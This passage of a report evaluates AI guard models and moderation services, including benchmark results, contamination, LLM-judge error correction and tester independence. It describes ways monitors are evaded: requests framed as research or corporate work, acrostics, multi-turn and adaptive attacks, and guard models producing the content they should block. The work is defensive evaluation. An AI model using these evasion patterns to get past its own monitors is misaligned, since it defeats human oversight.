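BELLS-O found a different result for content moderation, mainly because it tested different specialists. Mariaccia and colleagues had chosen products that an earlier benchmark left out, and four of the five were not guard models trained to classify content. They tested one such model, Llama Guard 4, on undisguised prompts, where it caught between 43% and 87% depending on the category. BELLS-O added stronger guard models, including Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, and these matched the best generalists.

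The earlier conclusion mostly holds for jailbreaks. General
models are still the only systems in BELLS-O that combine a high detection rate with a tolerable false-positive rate. Prompt injection is a new exception, although that result might change if the generalist models received a different instruction.

The 2025 study also found that models often answer requests that they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it labelled harmful when separately asked to classify them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A deployer might therefore gain some protection by running a second copy of the application's own model as a monitor, even though the two copies share many weaknesses.

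### New prompts and lower scores

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 study by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as legitimate work, such as academic research or a company's security test.

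Every model for which Young reports both scores was less accurate on the new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

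These figures measure accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts combined, and the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts (about 500 of 1,300) than the new set (10 of 145). A model that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

The change in the mix of prompts seems to explain most of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop, because its overall results imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in each set. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop reflects worse detection.

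A small drop in accuracy on new prompts is a poor basis for choosing a monitor, since a monitor that guessed at random would show almost no drop. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But its accuracy was low to begin with, and it wrongly handled about a third of the harmless prompts. Its 49.7% on the new prompts is also not clearly better than the 46.9% of a larger model in the same family, given a margin of error of about eight points.

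#### Why Qwen3Guard scored 94.9% in BELLS-O

Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests in BELLS-O but at most 36% of the harmful new prompts in Young's study. BELLS-O's content test consists of undisguised requests that two researchers agreed were harmful, whereas Young's new prompts hide their purpose, and some are harmful only on a strict reading. Published examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund after a bereavement. A guard model that has not seen the shop's refund policy has no obvious reason to call the plea unsafe.

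Settings may also contribute. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt safe, unsafe or "controversial". Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful; counting it as safe would have made Qwen3Guard's detection rate 82.3%. Young's description of how the study read the models' answers mentions only safe and unsafe labels. If Young's study counted "controversial" as safe, that alone would lower Qwen3Guard's score.

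#### Does the drop prove contamination?

A large drop on new prompts could mean that a model had seen the public prompts during training and learned their labels, which is known as contamination. Young raises this possibility but says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style and subtlety, and the person who wrote them expected them to work. Any of these differences could lower the score.

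BELLS-O provides some evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. About 680 of its 1,100 harmful requests were newly written rather than taken from published collections, and Qwen3Guard missed about 56 requests in total. Even if all the misses were among the new requests, it caught more than 90% of them. Qwen3Guard can evidently recognise harmful requests it has never seen if they are plainly worded, so its trouble with Young's prompts probably has more to do with their framing than their newness.

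The ten guard models missed 87% of requests framed as corporate business and 74% of those framed as research. They missed 46% of older jailbreaks that people had posted online, and between 8% and 24% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection. The 87% figure is rough because there were only 28 business prompts, but the pattern is what one would expect if guard models rely heavily on explicit wording.

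#### Answers instead of verdicts

Two of the guard models in Young's study sometimes responded like chatbots instead of classifying. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these responses were harmless role play, but others contained content the monitor should have blocked, such as a complete fake news article. The study found these cases by searching automatically for long, conversational responses, and confirmed a sample by hand.

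Young describes this as turning a defence into a means of attack, which is true only if the monitor's text can reach the user. In most applications, only the deployer's software reads that text. The more ordinary danger is that the software searches for the word "unsafe", doesn't find it in the fake article, and lets the original request through.

How often a guard model fails to return a valid verdict may depend on the prompts and the instructions. In BELLS-O, the same NVIDIA model returned a verdict on all 1,400 requests, which were undisguised and in the model's own input format. Deployers can protect themselves by treating anything other than a valid verdict as a failure and deciding in advance how to handle it.

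### Bigger tests, with other problems

Testing a guard model on more prompts makes the result more precise but doesn't correct errors in the labels. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published GuardBench in 2024. It combines 40 datasets and originally covered 13 models. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, GuardBench came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and five of its datasets were new. In 2025, Bassani and Sanchez published a study of the robustness of 15 guard models.

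The GuardBench leaderboard uses more than 30,000 English prompts, similar numbers in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and more than 33,000 conversations in which a model's answer may be unsafe. IBM Research reported scores of 85% and 86% for its four best Granite Guardian models, and said they did well in other languages although it had trained them only on English data. This is useful evidence for a shop with customers in Italy, but the leaderboard reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number, so the shop could not tell which to expect.

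Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 items in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They combined four public datasets and kept items in eight categories, including violence, self-harm, harassment and profanity. They removed items on cybercrime and weapons, which they classed as security rather than safety.

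About 85% of the items came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text fragments that Perspective, an automatic scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had rated for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted any fragment scoring above 0.5 as unsafe, so for most of the test, "unsafe" means that another classifier found the text toxic. Moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe items from 90.6% to 24.5%, but the ranking of the leading models stayed the same.

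Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 guard models by detection rate because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard came first, detecting 84.0% of the unsafe items, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. A program that flagged everything would have ranked above all 14 models. It would also have had an F1 score of 0.71, higher than eight of the models, because more than half the items are unsafe.

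OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b ranked near the bottom of the larger test, catching 24.9%, but it caught 89.0% of harmful requests in BELLS-O. The results by category help explain the difference. In the larger test, it caught 61% of the items about suicide and self-harm but less than 9% of the profanity. Llama Guard 4 showed a similar pattern, catching 81% of the violence and 12% of the profanity. These models may apply a policy that does not treat swearing as unsafe, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they would catch a dangerous request.

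The smaller datasets also produced odd results. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of plainly forbidden requests, while the next four models caught all of them. This result is hard to reconcile with Qwen3Guard's performance in BELLS-O, and a deployer would want to find out why they differ before relying on either figure.

### Commercial moderation services

Companies sold automatic moderation for social media and comment sections well before they sold monitors for AI applications, and some deployers use the older services for both. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five of these older services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries drawn from four datasets of hateful and harmless text. Like most buyers, they had no access to the models themselves.

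Amazon's service did well on longer comments with explicit hate speech, where it missed 8.1% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of hate speech without slurs or obvious insults, Amazon's service missed 51.9% of the hateful items and Perspective missed 75.4%. Perspective's scores also supplied most of the labels for the 14-model comparison, so that comparison may have counted some subtly hateful text as safe.

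The services also flagged harmless text. Google's flagged 58.4% of the harmless long comments and 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", and wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or using reclaimed slurs. For the online shop, such a monitor could block a customer who complains that a delivery driver insulted them, because the complaint repeats the insult.

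Part of the problem was the threshold separating acceptable from unacceptable scores. On ToxiGen, Perspective classified 61.6% of the items correctly, but given a random pair of one hateful and one harmless item, it would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. The scores therefore contained information that the classifications lost, and a deployer could have recovered some of it by choosing a better threshold. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give more guidance on this.

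The audit dates from 2024 and covers only hate speech, so it doesn't show how good these services are now or how well they handle other harms. BELLS-O has more recent figures. In a single run, a Microsoft moderation service caught 90% of the hate speech but only 13% of the requests that would violate someone's privacy and 7% of those about cyber-attacks. A service can be good at moderating comments and still be a weak monitor for an AI assistant, because people ask assistants for help with many other kinds of harm.

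### Where the studies agree

The table compares detection rates for guard models that appear in at least two of the studies. A dash means the study did not test that model.

| Guard model | Waibl and colleagues: plain requests | Young: harmful prompts, public and new | Harsh and colleagues: mostly toxic fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 94.9% | 82.0% | 84.0% (smaller version) |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 93.1% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
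| WildGuard | 92.5% | 78.0% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | — | 24.9% |
| Nemotron guard model 8B | 87.6% | 44.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | — | 33.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 44.9% | 45.5% |

Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate of any guard model in all three studies, and Granite Guardian and WildGuard were close behind in each. This is reasonable evidence that all three are competent at spotting explicit harm. Their false-positive rates varied much more between studies. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts in BELLS-O, about 9% in Young's study and about 46% in the 14-model comparison, so an organization using it could not predict its own false-positive rate from these results.

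Monitors also miss more when the harm is less explicit. In the 14-model comparison, Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of items in the explicit categories and 83% in the implicit ones. Young found the same pattern with respectable-sounding requests, and Hartmann and colleagues found it with hate speech that avoids slurs. This is probably the best-supported finding, because the teams used different monitors, data and definitions of harm. Some general-purpose models are better at catching disguised requests. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 caught more than 90% of harmful requests for seven of the nine groups of jailbreak techniques.

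Monitors often raise false alarms because they have learned to flag a feature that tends to accompany harm, even when it appears in harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues saw moderation services react to the name of a group, and Waibl and colleagues saw jailbreak detectors react to an unusual format.

A guard model's size is a poor guide to its quality. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between size and detection rate (a correlation of 0.21 across 14 models, which could easily be chance). In BELLS-O, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of harmful requests, about two percentage points fewer than the 8-billion-parameter version. Young reports that smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard did better than larger ones. However, the smaller Llama Guard also flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger, so it may have done better only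 because it labels more prompts unsafe overall.

A monitor's suitability also depends on the domain. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains and found that they had clear specialities. LLM Guard did particularly well on social media, and its detection rate ranged from 33% to 90% across the benchmark. That is far better than its near-zero result on direct requests in the 2025 BELLS study. The two teams may have used different parts of LLM Guard, which is a toolkit, but a buyer who read only one study would form a very different opinion of the product depending on which one it was.

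Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the 14-model comparison, treating Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe would have cut its detection rate from 84% to 47% and moved it from first place to tenth. A deployer that chooses a model from a leaderboard but doesn't use the same setting may get a much weaker monitor than it expected.

For a deployer that runs an agent, the largest gap is in what these studies tested. BELLS, BELLS-O and Young's study all used single messages, so they don't cover attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. BELLS-O also leaves out agents and real customer traffic. Its results could help the shop choose a monitor for customer messages, but they don't measure whether that monitor would stop the assistant from issuing 500 refunds.

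## When can a monitor's test score be trusted?

A test score is good evidence of how a monitor will perform in use if the test items were new to it, people checked the labels, the attackers could change their attacks after failing, and the harmless messages resembled the deployer's own traffic. Published scores seldom meet all four conditions, and they can be far off. For example, a monitor that catches 95.6% of prompt injections in a benchmark could still be wrong in more than 99% of the alerts it raises in use.

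### Test items the monitor has seen before

A monitor can get a test item right because its developer trained it on that item. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, disclose this problem in their own product, a small guard model for Russian and English. The model caught 4,413 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections (99.9%), but at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with the training data.

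Copied items can't fully account for the score. Even if all four misses were among the roughly 3,200 attacks with no detected match, the monitor still caught 99.9% of those. But it caught only 88% of the same 4,417 attacks in English. The gap may reflect the monitor's mostly Russian training, or the Russian attacks with no detected match may still closely resemble the training data.

A test can also lose its value even when nobody trains on it. Oblakov and colleagues used three of their four main evaluation sets to decide which changes to keep during development. A developer who always keeps the version with the best score gradually fits the monitor to the test. In the team's comparison of 35 guard models, their own came third overall, but fifth without the three groups of tests they had written. As a safeguard, they set aside another collection of tests and ran it only once, after finishing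 the model.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a classifier's test score can depend on the test prompts resembling its training prompts. Fomin trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and measured how often they scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. They did so 99.6% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the other 17 and testing on the one left out, the figure fell to 91.2%. The error rate therefore rose from about 4 in 1,000 pairs to 88 in 1,000.

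The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could score well by treating anything that resembled an office email as safe. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Several standard fixes failed to close the gap.

Vendors can run the same leave-one-out test while they develop a monitor, but a buyer can't because the test requires retraining the monitor. The buyer can instead test the monitor on prompts written after the vendor finished that version, and keep them private, since a vendor that sees the prompts and the results can tune the next version to them.

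Public prompt collections are a poor way to test a monitor. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on attack detectors, well-known injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the training data of the language models underlying today's detectors. One of the datasets it names, from the company deepset, supplied part of the injection test in BELLS-O. The effect on scores may be small, because a model trained on a prompt has not necessarily learned its label. Qwen3Guard's score fell steeply on the new prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, but probably more because of how those prompts framed their requests than because the public prompts were in its training data.

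#### When a related model writes the test

Waibl and colleagues found a subtler kind of familiarity while building BELLS-O. In their first run, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of harmful requests and won by a wide margin. This looked suspicious because an uncensored version of another Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. They concluded that the writing carried a "fingerprint", a statistical pattern that a related model can detect but a human reader would not notice.

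To remove the pattern, the researchers had a model from outside the test paraphrase those 380 requests. Ministral's detection rate across all 1,100 requests fell three points to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed materially. That is about 33 more misses, all of which must come from the 380 paraphrased requests, so Ministral's detection rate on those fell by almost nine points. If paraphrasing had just made the requests vaguer, the other monitors should have missed more of them too. The explanation is convincing, although the evidence comes from one model in one run and the researchers did not test for the fingerprint directly.

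In the final version, 20 of 24 monitors did slightly better on the model-written requests than on the others, and the Mistral models benefited no more than the rest. Waibl and colleagues could not make this comparison for harmful answers, because a model had written all of them. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on those answers, 96.1%, but its lead is small enough to be chance. Testers can reduce the risk by including human-written items, reporting results for the two kinds separately, and naming the model that wrote the rest.

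### Labels assigned by another language model

A monitor's test score also depends on the test cases being labeled correctly. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so testers often use an LLM judge instead, and the judge's mistakes cause errors in the monitor's score.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five methods to attack four language models with 100 harmful requests, and people rated the answers for harmfulness. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests.

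Earlier studies had found that judges agreed well with people. The paper attributes the difference to distribution shift, meaning the data differ from those used to validate the judge. Attacks can produce garbled or odd answers, models differ in how they write, and some harms are harder to recognise than others. Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" did not help, because the judges often scored harmless answers as high as harmful ones.

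The way the researchers selected the answers limits this conclusion. The annotators saw only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. This removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The annotators rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper swaps the two percentages), so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. Since language models tend to make similar mistakes, a sample full of one judge's errors is likely to be hard for the others. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, and a judge's accuracy over all answers would be higher.

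Higher overall accuracy would not necessarily make the published figures reliable. An attack's success rate is based on the number of answers the judge flags, so it includes false alarms. The problem is worst for attacks that try many variations of a request and count as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack of this kind looked the most successful before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the least successful afterwards.

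Judges can also miss unsafe answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven guard models as judges of 35,508 answers to disguised requests in Chinese. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. They did especially badly on acrostics, where the first characters of successive lines spell out a hidden message. One type of acrostic produced 976 unsafe answers and only 96 safe ones. The judge that did best on these answers caught 26% of the unsafe ones (about 258), so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the attack usually failed.

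Most of the reference labels in this study also came from language models. Three models voted on each answer, and a fourth reviewed any disagreements. Three human experts then checked 20% of the unanimous labels and 40% to 80% of the others. The results therefore partly measure how much small judges disagree with larger ones. If the larger models made the same mistakes, many of those mistakes could remain in the unanimous labels that the experts didn't check.

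Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix judging errors either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but still disagreed with the human labels. Testers need people to label a random sample of the answers, including those the judge passed as harmless. Testers can then estimate how often the judge passes harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones, and correct for both errors.

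#### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The rate that the judge reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

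Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags the answers to 20% of attacks as harmful. The true attack success rate is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%, a third of the measured rate. In 1,000 attacks, the judge would have correctly flagged 60 of the 67 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 140 of the 933 harmless ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flags that are right. In this example, 60 of the 200 flags are right, so the corrected rate is 6.0%. It leaves out the seven harmful answers that the judge missed. The researchers could not have estimated such misses from their human labels, because the annotators never saw the answers that StrongREJECT passed.

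The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty. If these estimates, 0.90 and 0.85, came from human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 14%, however many answers the judge scores. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the answers are harmless. The tester should therefore spend most of any extra labelling budget on harmless answers.

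The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced sample has a denominator of 0.10, so a one-point error in its specificity could move the corrected rate by up to ten points. In the example above, the same error would move it by about 1.2 points. With a judge that poor, a tester would do better to have people label the answers.

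A judge can also be more accurate on one system's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark biology answers from two models, and the denominator was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using one model's figures to correct both can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's cases, the wrong model came out as more accurate, with high confidence, after the correction. A tester comparing an application with and without a monitor should therefore check the judge on answers from both set-ups, because the answers that get past a monitor may be unusual.

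### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most scores in the studies of guard models come from fixed collections of prompts. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it, try again and keep whatever works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how much difference this can make for an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%.

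The testers developed these attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% does not come from tailoring the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel. This suggests an attacker might not need to know much about a particular company's application.

NIST's experiment tested the agent's own model, not a separate monitor. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences, including the PIGuard detector. The best attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the adaptive attacks were run on 40 especially vulnerable cases and the fixed ones on 420. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, however,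 a separate guard model held up well against an adaptive search designed to evade it.

Repetition helps attackers even if they change nothing, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. For five malicious tasks, NIST found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The average does not show the large differences in success rate between tasks, or that stealing a large amount of data does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

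With enough attackers, at least one will probably succeed. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. Knowing that testers broke a monitor is therefore less useful than knowing how many attempts they needed, how long they spent and whether they could see its verdicts.

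Attacks that beat the more resistant models in the contest often also worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was less common. If the same is true of monitors, a tester with little time could start with attacks that have beaten a strong monitor.

The result of an adaptive test depends on who runs it and for how long. A monitor that an inexperienced team fails to break in two days may be less secure than one that an expert team breaks after two weeks. Fixed tests are easier to repeat, so they are still useful for comparing monitors or checking that an update has not made a monitor worse. A buyer needs both, and should give the adaptive test more weight when deciding whether a monitor can resist attack.

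#### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. (The earlier figure of 1.3% for 300 harmless prompts comes from a slightly more cautious, two-sided interval.)

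The trials have to be independent. When Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against a model in Claude Code, none succeeded with auto mode on. Treating these as 720 independent trials would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4%. But repeating a scenario doesn't test a new attack, and counting each scenario as one trial would put the limit at about 4%.

The rule also assumes that the test items are a random sample of what the monitor will face, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random. Suppose a monitor misses one wording in every 10,000. A random test of 300 would find no misses 97% of the time, and the tester would correctly conclude that the miss rate on randomly chosen wordings is below 1%. An attacker trying wordings at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and could need far fewer by learning from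 each failure. The NIST contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so an attacker could plausibly make that many. The attacker can then send the successful wording to every shop that uses the monitor, and the monitor will miss it every time.

The rule still works for inputs that nobody has chosen in order to defeat the monitor. If the online shop takes a random sample of 3,000 messages from honest customers and the monitor flags none of them, its false-positive rate on that kind of traffic is probably below 0.1%.

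### Harmless messages unlike real traffic

A false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless messages the tester chose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two text-based guards blocked harmful prompts than harmless ones. With ordinary harmless prompts, the difference was 87 percentage points for the first guard and 80 for the second. When the harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult and the harmful prompts stayed the same, the difference fell to 22 for the first guard and 71 for the second, which reversed their ranking.

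Even a small change in how people type can raise a monitor's false-positive rate. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests typed normally, but 26.2% when the text looked as if the user had forgotten to switch keyboard layout. A shop with Russian customers would need to know how often they make that mistake to predict its own false-positive rate. Many vendors don't give buyers a false-positive rate to start from. *Gate AI* found that it was the measure reported least often in published results for competing detectors.

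The false-positive rate matters so much because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 contain a prompt injection. The table applies the rates that Waibl and colleagues measured for the two detectors that caught the most injections in BELLS-O.

| | Lakera Guard, default settings | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| False-positive rate | 14.4% | 0.3% |
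| Injections caught, out of 100 | 96 | 92 |
| False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless requests | 14,386 | 300 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.7% | 23.5% |

Lakera Guard catches about four more injections than PIGuard but raises about 14,000 more false alarms. If staff spent one minute on each alert, reviewing them would take about 241 hours with Lakera Guard and six and a half hours with PIGuard. The shop could avoid this review by automatically blocking every flagged request, but with Lakera Guard it would then block one legitimate request in seven.

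These rates come from two public collections, so the rates on real traffic may be quite different. Check Point reports a false-alarm rate of less than 0.5% for Lakera Guard after tuning. At that rate, at least 16% of its alerts would be real, provided that the tuning did not also make it miss more injections. PIGuard's false-alarm rate could be higher than the measured 0.3%, since it flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in the BELLS-O jailbreak test. If it flagged 1% of the shop's harmless requests, only about 8% of its alerts would be real.

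The number of attacks is just as uncertain. If the 100,000 requests contained 10 injections instead of 100, only about 3% of PIGuard's alerts would be real, even with the same error rates. A benchmark can't measure how common attacks are in the shop's traffic or how often the monitor will flag its honest customers. To estimate the false-positive rate, the shop needs people to label a random sample of its own messages. A random sample is much less useful for counting attacks this rare, because 1,000 messages would contain only one injection on average, even at the higher attack rate.

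## Who is independent enough to test monitors, and can they get access?

Everyone who tests monitors has some stake in the result. Academic and non-profit researchers have the least to gain from any one product's score, but they can usually test only what they can download or reach through an ordinary account. Paid testers can get more access to the product. How much a buyer can trust them depends largely on who pays them and who decides what to publish.

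### What each tester stands to gain

Guardrails AI sells monitors and also ranks them in its *AI Guardrails Index*, which covers 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of a customer's competitors. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products lead most of the categories, and Guardrails AI (2025) told potential customers much the same in its launch announcement.

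Guardrails AI could have got this result without cheating, because it chose the categories, the test data and the scoring. A company that has built a detector for competitors' names will probably think of the same cases when it writes a test for such detectors. Some of its leads are also small, such as 0.766 against the runner-up's 0.752 on made-up answers. The index does report speed as well as accuracy, and it links to the test data for competitor mentions, so a rival could rerun that comparison. The order of the top few products means little, but a buyer could reasonably use the index to find products to try.

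Vendors also choose which outside results to publicise. IBM Research announced that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. IBM did not create that benchmark, so this is better evidence than a vendor's own ranking. But a vendor whose model came ninth would probably not have announced it, so the results that reach buyers are better than average.

Companies that sell attacks have the opposite incentive. Mindgard, a security firm that grew out of research at Lancaster University, launched a service called GuardBuster in June 2026. According to *Mindgard launches GuardBuster to test AI guardrails* (Salivio, 2026), the service attacks monitors with psychological pressure, altered characters, and manipulation spread over several turns, and is meant to imitate attackers who adapt. Tests like this are needed because most published ones use fixed prompts.

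Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* describes how a buyer's own trial can go wrong. The vendor may supply the test prompts, or cite a public benchmark that it has had plenty of time to prepare for. Buyers who try to write their own attacks often lack the expertise and ask the vendor for advice. The account is convincing, but the remedy it suggests is to hire independent attackers, a service Mindgard sells.

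Mindgard also says it has not yet seen a monitor that could withstand its adaptive attacks. That is plausible, since every model in the NIST contest failed at least once, but a buyer choosing between two monitors also needs to know how many attempts each bypass took. A deployer that hires Mindgard can at least expect it not to flatter the vendor. However, testers have a weaker case for selling another test if they find nothing, so they may present a trivial bypass as a serious one.

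A company such as CrowdStrike may also end up owning both a monitor and an attack-testing firm, so a buyer should ask whether the tester or its parent company sells a competing product.

Academics usually have no product to sell, but they can publish a surprising failure more easily than an unremarkable pass. Non-profits that exist to reduce AI risks might also be more willing to publish alarming results. Waibl and colleagues carried out BELLS-O within a research programme on AI alignment, in collaboration with CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, and with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the researchers works for a monitor vendor. BELLS-O's results were more favourable to specialised monitors than those of the group's earlier study, which is some evidence that the researchers were not seeking out failures.

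The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which created GuardBench, also has no monitor to sell. But it has no commercial pressure to keep its benchmark up to date. Waibl and colleagues note that GuardBench predates the current generation of monitors and reports neither cost nor speed, although its leaderboard did add some later models, including IBM's.

### Getting hold of the product

Guard models that anyone can download are easy to test. A researcher can keep the exact version, send it any prompt, and let others repeat the experiment without asking the developer. This is probably why academic studies rely heavily on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, for example, covers ten publicly available models and no closed products.

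*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives two reasons for leaving out proprietary models. Companies often update or withdraw these models without notice, so other researchers could not repeat the work. Submitting harmful queries also frequently led to account suspensions. Suspensions can bias the results, because if a provider cuts off an account after the most alarming prompts, the remaining results come from the milder ones.

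The suspensions are understandable, because a provider that receives hundreds of requests for bomb recipes can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. They especially hinder tests of generalist monitors, which run on services meant for ordinary use. In BELLS-O, providers sometimes blocked a prompt before the model could give a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues counted the block as a detection. This is fair in that the harmful message did not get through. But the score then partly measures the provider's own filter, and a deployer with a different provider or account settings might not get the same protection.

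Silent updates can make a result out of date even when the test runs smoothly. Suppose a researcher tests Larkfield Screen, the fictional vendor's monitor, in March and publishes in June. If Larkfield has changed the model in between, the score may describe a version that is no longer sold. A researcher can check for changes during the test by sending the same small set of prompts at the beginning and the end. Changes after publication are harder to catch unless the vendor publishes version numbers. In Mozilla.ai's registry of monitor scores, two scores count as comparable only if the test conditions match, down to the revision of the dataset, according to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*.

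Outsiders may also test a different configuration from the one customers use. Waibl and colleagues ran Lakera Guard on its free tier with default settings. Check Point's much lower false-alarm figure comes from paying customers after tuning, and an outsider cannot reproduce it without help from one of those customers.

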